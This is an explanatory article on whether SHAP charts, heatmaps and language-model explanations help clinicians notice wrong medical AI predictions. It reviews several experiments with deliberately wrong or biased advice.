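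In the examples below, a predicted risk is wrong if it is far from the share of similar patients who deteriorate. A prediction of 40% isn't wrong just because the patient recovers, since six in ten such patients should recover. Experiments mostly use a simpler standard and count advice as wrong if it contradicts an expert panel or the known diagnosis.

### Five faults

A chart is better suited to revealing a mistyped input than any other fault. Suppose the invented intensive care patient's lactate is really 1.4 mmol/L, which is normal, but someone entered 4.1. The lactate bar adds 1.10 log-odds, which is correct for 4.1, so the bar itself doesn't look odd. If a lactate of 1.4 contributes nothing, the predicted risk should be 18%, not 40%. A doctor can catch the mistake by comparing the value printed beside the feature's name with the laboratory result. Without printed values, the only clue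 is a long lactate bar for a patient whose lactate the doctor remembers as normal.

A bigger typing error isn't always easier to see in the bars. If someone enters a lactate of 41, a linear model gives it a very long bar. But a model built from decision trees treats all values above its highest lactate cut-off alike, so 41 may get the same bar as 10. It would be safer for software to reject such a value before the model runs than to rely on someone to spot it.

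The bars also look normal when the model never receives a decisive finding. Another 78-year-old on the same ward has normal breathing, lactate and blood pressure. Age adds 0.40, lactate and respiratory rate each subtract 0.20, blood pressure subtracts 0.30, and the predicted risk is 7.6%. A radiologist then phones to report a perforated bowel. The prediction is now useless, although every bar is still correct for its input.

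The doctor has to know about the scan and know that the model doesn't use it. The chart may not show whether the model uses the scan, because a waterfall plot combines small contributions in one row. A doctor who sees no bar for the scan can't tell whether the model lacks it or gave it little weight. Missing inputs are a realistic worry. *Machine Learning–Based Asthma Attack Prediction Models From Routinely Collected Electronic Health Records*, a systematic scoping review, lists missing relevant variables as a limitation of several models, including one with SHAP explanations.

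A feature that depends on what staff did can produce a falsely reassuring bar. Suppose the ward model also uses whether anyone has measured the patient's lactate. Doctors tend to order the test when they are worried, so an unmeasured lactate lowers the predicted risk and gets a blue bar. If the doctor on duty was too busy to order the test, the bar is misleading. To notice the problem, a clinician has to recognize that "lactate not measured" reflects a colleague's decision and ask the reason for it.

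Other features of this kind are harder to recognise. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn to associate being female with a lower risk. A blue bar for sex wouldn't look strange, because some diseases really are less common in women. To notice the problem, the clinician would have to know how doctors had diagnosed the patients in the training data.

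A standard SHAP chart doesn't show whether the training data included many patients like the current one, or any. Suppose the ward model was trained only on patients over 40 and the hospital uses it for a 17-year-old. If the model uses decision trees, it has no age cut-off below 40, so she gets the same prediction and the same bars as a 41-year-old with the same measurements. Clinicians need to know which patients the model was trained on, so a developer could print this below the chart and add a warning when few training records resemble the patient.

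Finally, the explanation may misdescribe the model. Suppose a software update swaps the labels of two features. If it swaps age and respiratory rate, the chart shows 0.60 for age and 0.40 for fast breathing, and few doctors would notice. If it swaps respiratory rate and blood pressure, fast breathing seems to lower the risk and normal blood pressure to raise it, which looks absurd. The bars add up to the same output in both cases, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error.

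A doctor who sees the absurd version of the chart can't tell whether the model or the chart is wrong, and may reject a sound prediction. Changing the respiratory rate in the software and seeing how the prediction changes would help, but a doctor on a ward may not have the time or access to do this.

### How much does an odd chart tell a clinician?

Correct predictions sometimes have odd bars too, so the value of odd bars as a warning depends on how much more often they appear with wrong predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 20 are wrong. The bars look odd for 30% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones. A clinician then sees 14 charts with odd bars, six of them for wrong predictions. A prediction with odd bars therefore has a 43% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all predictions, which is a good reason to look at the patient again.

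The other 86 charts look normal, but 14 of them belong to wrong predictions, so a normal-looking chart lowers the chance of an error only from 20% to 16%. If odd charts were equally common among right and wrong predictions, a chart's appearance would give no information about errors.

### Why many studies can't answer the question

Some experiments can't test whether clinicians notice wrong predictions because they include none. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, which it lists as a limitation. The Doctor AI experiment also used only correct advice. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) nevertheless cite that experiment in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* as evidence that explanations can hinder error detection.

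Average accuracy also doesn't show whether clinicians notice wrong predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. Even a larger gain could have come entirely from doctors accepting more correct predictions, without catching more wrong ones.

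### Wrong advice on antidepressants

In August 2019, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues ran an early experiment with deliberate errors, published as *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them in psychiatry, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five scenarios without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation.

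One in three recommendations was wrong, meaning that the top drug was one that a panel of five specialists considered a poor choice. For example, the wrong recommendation for a patient with a history of hypertensive heart disease was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure. Clinicians' choices scored 1 if the panel considered them best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. Without advice, clinicians averaged 0.357.

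| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four items from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The placebo was a sentence stating that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with the feature-based explanation, which highlighted four items from the patient's history. They scored significantly lower than with no advice, but not significantly lower than with wrong advice and no explanation. Highlighting features therefore did not protect clinicians from errors, but the evidence that it made their performance worse is only suggestive.

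When the advice was wrong, clinicians did best with the prescribing rules, though this difference was not significant either. The rules included reasons to avoid a drug as well as reasons to choose it, and someone looking for an error needs both. A SHAP chart also has bars in both directions, so it might help more than the four highlighted items. Jacobs and colleagues did not test one, so their result is evidence about feature explanations in general and not about contribution plots.

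Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose a drug that matched the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. But more familiarity went with slightly lower scores and slightly higher confidence, so clinicians who resisted the advice were not necessarily good at judging it. Someone who rejects nearly all advice will avoid most of its errors but also lose most of its benefit.

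### Biased models and chest X-rays

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used prediction errors with a consistent cause. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

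The study included three cases with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions. Without any model, clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

| Model | Change with prediction alone | Change with prediction and heatmap |
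|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the harm from the biased model.

The heatmaps for the model biased by age did contain a clue, because they highlighted signs such as low bone density instead of disease in the lungs. To use it, a clinician had to notice this, recognize that low bone density indicated age and conclude that the model was relying on age instead of evidence of pneumonia.

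A contribution plot, which this study did not test, would make the influence of age easier to see by printing "age 84" beside a long red bar. However, pneumonia is more common in old age, so the bar could look sensible. To recognise the bias, the clinician would need to know roughly how much age should contribute.

### What intensive care doctors looked at

Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks dangerous. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin in a hospital's simulation suite. Each assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation and four explanations on a 60-inch screen and could change the doses.

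The researchers made up four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which advised extreme overdoses or underdoses. The explanations were a text comparing the recommended action with alternatives, a predicted change in mortality, a ranking of the five most important features, and the three most influential training cases. Only the feature ranking resembled a contribution chart, and doctors saw it together with the other three, so the study can't isolate its effect.

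In unsafe cases, doctors' eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times, compared with 704 in safe cases. They settled on the explanations an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The study was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations.

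The doctors resisted the unsafe advice more often than the safe advice. Their final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones. They apparently recognised an extreme dose without much help from the explanations shown with it.

The explanations had little chance to help, though. For each patient, Nagendran and colleagues used the same explanation whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A doctor could notice that nothing on the screen justified an extreme dose, but could not use differences between the explanations to tell which advice was wrong. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and explain that varying the explanations would have required more experimental groups.

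Eye movements are also hard to interpret. Of the four explanations, the training cases got the most looks relative to their size on the screen, but doctors rated them least useful, at 1.4 out of 4. The training cases had more text, so doctors may have looked at them longer just to read it.

### Skin images, the public and family doctors

A much larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The final version was published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

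Participants in the study saw the model's prediction and its confidence and, depending on their group, no explanation, a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by a language model. The study did not include contribution plots.

Lay people had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each of them saw 12 images, and the model was right about ten. Their accuracy changed as follows:

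| Explanation | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language model's text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The text made people follow the model more often in both situations. In one case, the model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the language model generated the explanation that the mole's two halves didn't match, which a lay person could easily find convincing.

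Yet the text also produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the model was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, adding the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when the model was wrong. If those differences held for other models, adding the text would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the text, even though it misled people most.

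The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in an image without a list of choices. Before they had help, only 11.5% of their first diagnoses were correct. The model's predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted its errors.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Accuracy of only 11.5% leaves little room for a decline. A physician could also replace one wrong diagnosis with the model's different wrong diagnosis without changing the accuracy score.

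The study's measure of deference has a similar weakness, because it counts participants as deferential if they got wrong every image that the model got wrong. Physicians saw about 2.5 such images each. A physician who ignored the model completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong. Many physicians who never deferred could therefore count as deferential. This also helps explain why physicians counted as deferential had much lower scores before seeing any advice.

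The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that expertise offers some protection against wrong predictions. This finding is not evidence that explanations offer such protection. The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the language model's text, a difference that was not statistically significant.

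### When the explanation is wrong

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the explanation's accuracy instead of the advice. The study showed 200 lay people artificial curves that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short section of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A coloured heatmap marked this section, but some groups saw a heatmap that covered only part of the section and part of an irrelevant neighbouring area.

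Participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 curves and saw the answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback and described the pattern they thought the AI used. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the true section | Correct predictions | People who named the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
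| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive. At 70%, people did significantly worse than with the fully correct heatmap and only a little better than guessing. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so they could not rely on their own impressions to spot a faulty explanation.

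The study did not test contribution plots or clinicians, and participants did not have to decide whether an explanation was faulty. Baer and colleagues also chose artificial curves so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. A doctor can use medical knowledge to notice that fast breathing should not lower the risk of deterioration. But if the feature is less familiar or the mistake makes medical sense, the doctor may be in much the same position as these participants. Doctors also won't usually get 20 practice cases with immediate answers.

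### Persuasion or checking?

One view is that explanations work mainly by persuading people. The dermatology results for lay people fit this view well, since the most fluent explanation had the largest effect in both directions. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment by Shafti and others in which an explanation made advice more influential among non-clinicians, but the explanation's quality made no difference. People may treat the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice is good.

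In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT account of the dermatology study, Xu argues that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. The best support for this is that physicians' confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy when they saw the language model's text, compared with 0.08 without AI. Baer and colleagues also cite a bird identification study by Morrison and others in which misleading explanations were particularly harmful to non-experts.

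But expertise did not prevent the harm in the other experiments. Jacobs and colleagues tested mostly psychiatric clinicians on a psychiatric decision, and Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians on common hospital diagnoses. Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both studies. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study, who all saw SHAP charts, also accepted most of the wrong predictions.

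A doctor who knows the usual vasopressor dose can reject an extreme recommendation without reading the explanation. The explanation adds protection only if it reveals something the doctor would not have noticed from the prediction alone, such as a mistyped lactate. None of these experiments tested whether contribution charts help doctors notice such problems, although this is where the charts have their clearest advantage.

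A SHAP chart may also be less persuasive than text. In the dermatology study, heatmaps raised or lowered lay people's accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the prediction alone did. This is only weak evidence about contribution charts, which are a different kind of display. But it suggests caution about adding a language model's narrative to a chart, even though clinicians often like the combination.

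### Deciding before seeing the advice

If clinicians check advice best when they already have an opinion, software could prompt them to enter one before showing its advice. Xu and colleagues had participants make two decisions about each image. They randomly assigned one group to make a diagnosis before seeing the model's prediction, and the other to see the prediction for the first decision but not the second.

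Seeing the prediction first generally increased the share of deferential participants. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that saw the language model's text. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences.

These results support asking the human first less clearly than Xu and colleagues say, because the deference measure is unreliable for physicians and the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Asking first is still a reasonable precaution, since it did not reduce accuracy and leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice.

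Kraft and colleagues tested a similar idea with eight sleep specialists, who marked arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. The specialists worked alone, with an AI's help from the start, or with its help as a check after their own scoring. The AI was set to favour finding every arousal over avoiding false alarms, so the specialists had real mistakes to reject.

One version of the AI showed only its results. The transparent version also showed confidence scores and highlighted the parts of the signals that supported a detection. It included a bar chart of the most important signals across all recordings, but not a chart of positive and negative contributions for each case. When specialists used the AI as a later check, their median performance in finding individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the results alone.

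That is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but only eight people took part, and the confidence scores could have produced some of the benefit. The finding that specialists with AI outperformed unaided specialists also depended on the clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours people who agree with the AI.

The gain came with slower scoring, both with the transparent version and when help came as a later check. Most specialists preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. Kraft and colleagues also cite work by Buçinca and others in which people often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software prompted them to think deliberately. Slowing people down may therefore help them catch wrong suggestions, even though they dislike it.

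If recording a first judgement takes 20 seconds, a doctor with 30 patients spends ten minutes on it each ward round. The hospital could limit this step to decisions in which a mistake would be serious, or show the detailed explanation only when the doctor and the model disagree. Xu and colleagues suggest the latter, and also automatically requesting a second human opinion when the AI substantially changes a clinician's first assessment, but they tested neither suggestion.

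Asking doctors for their own judgment before showing them the prediction doesn't work as well for alerts. With a deterioration alert, the doctor learns that the predicted risk is high before having a reason to form an opinion. The software could withhold the exact risk and the plot until the doctor has examined the patient, but the doctor would still arrive at the bedside expecting to find something wrong.
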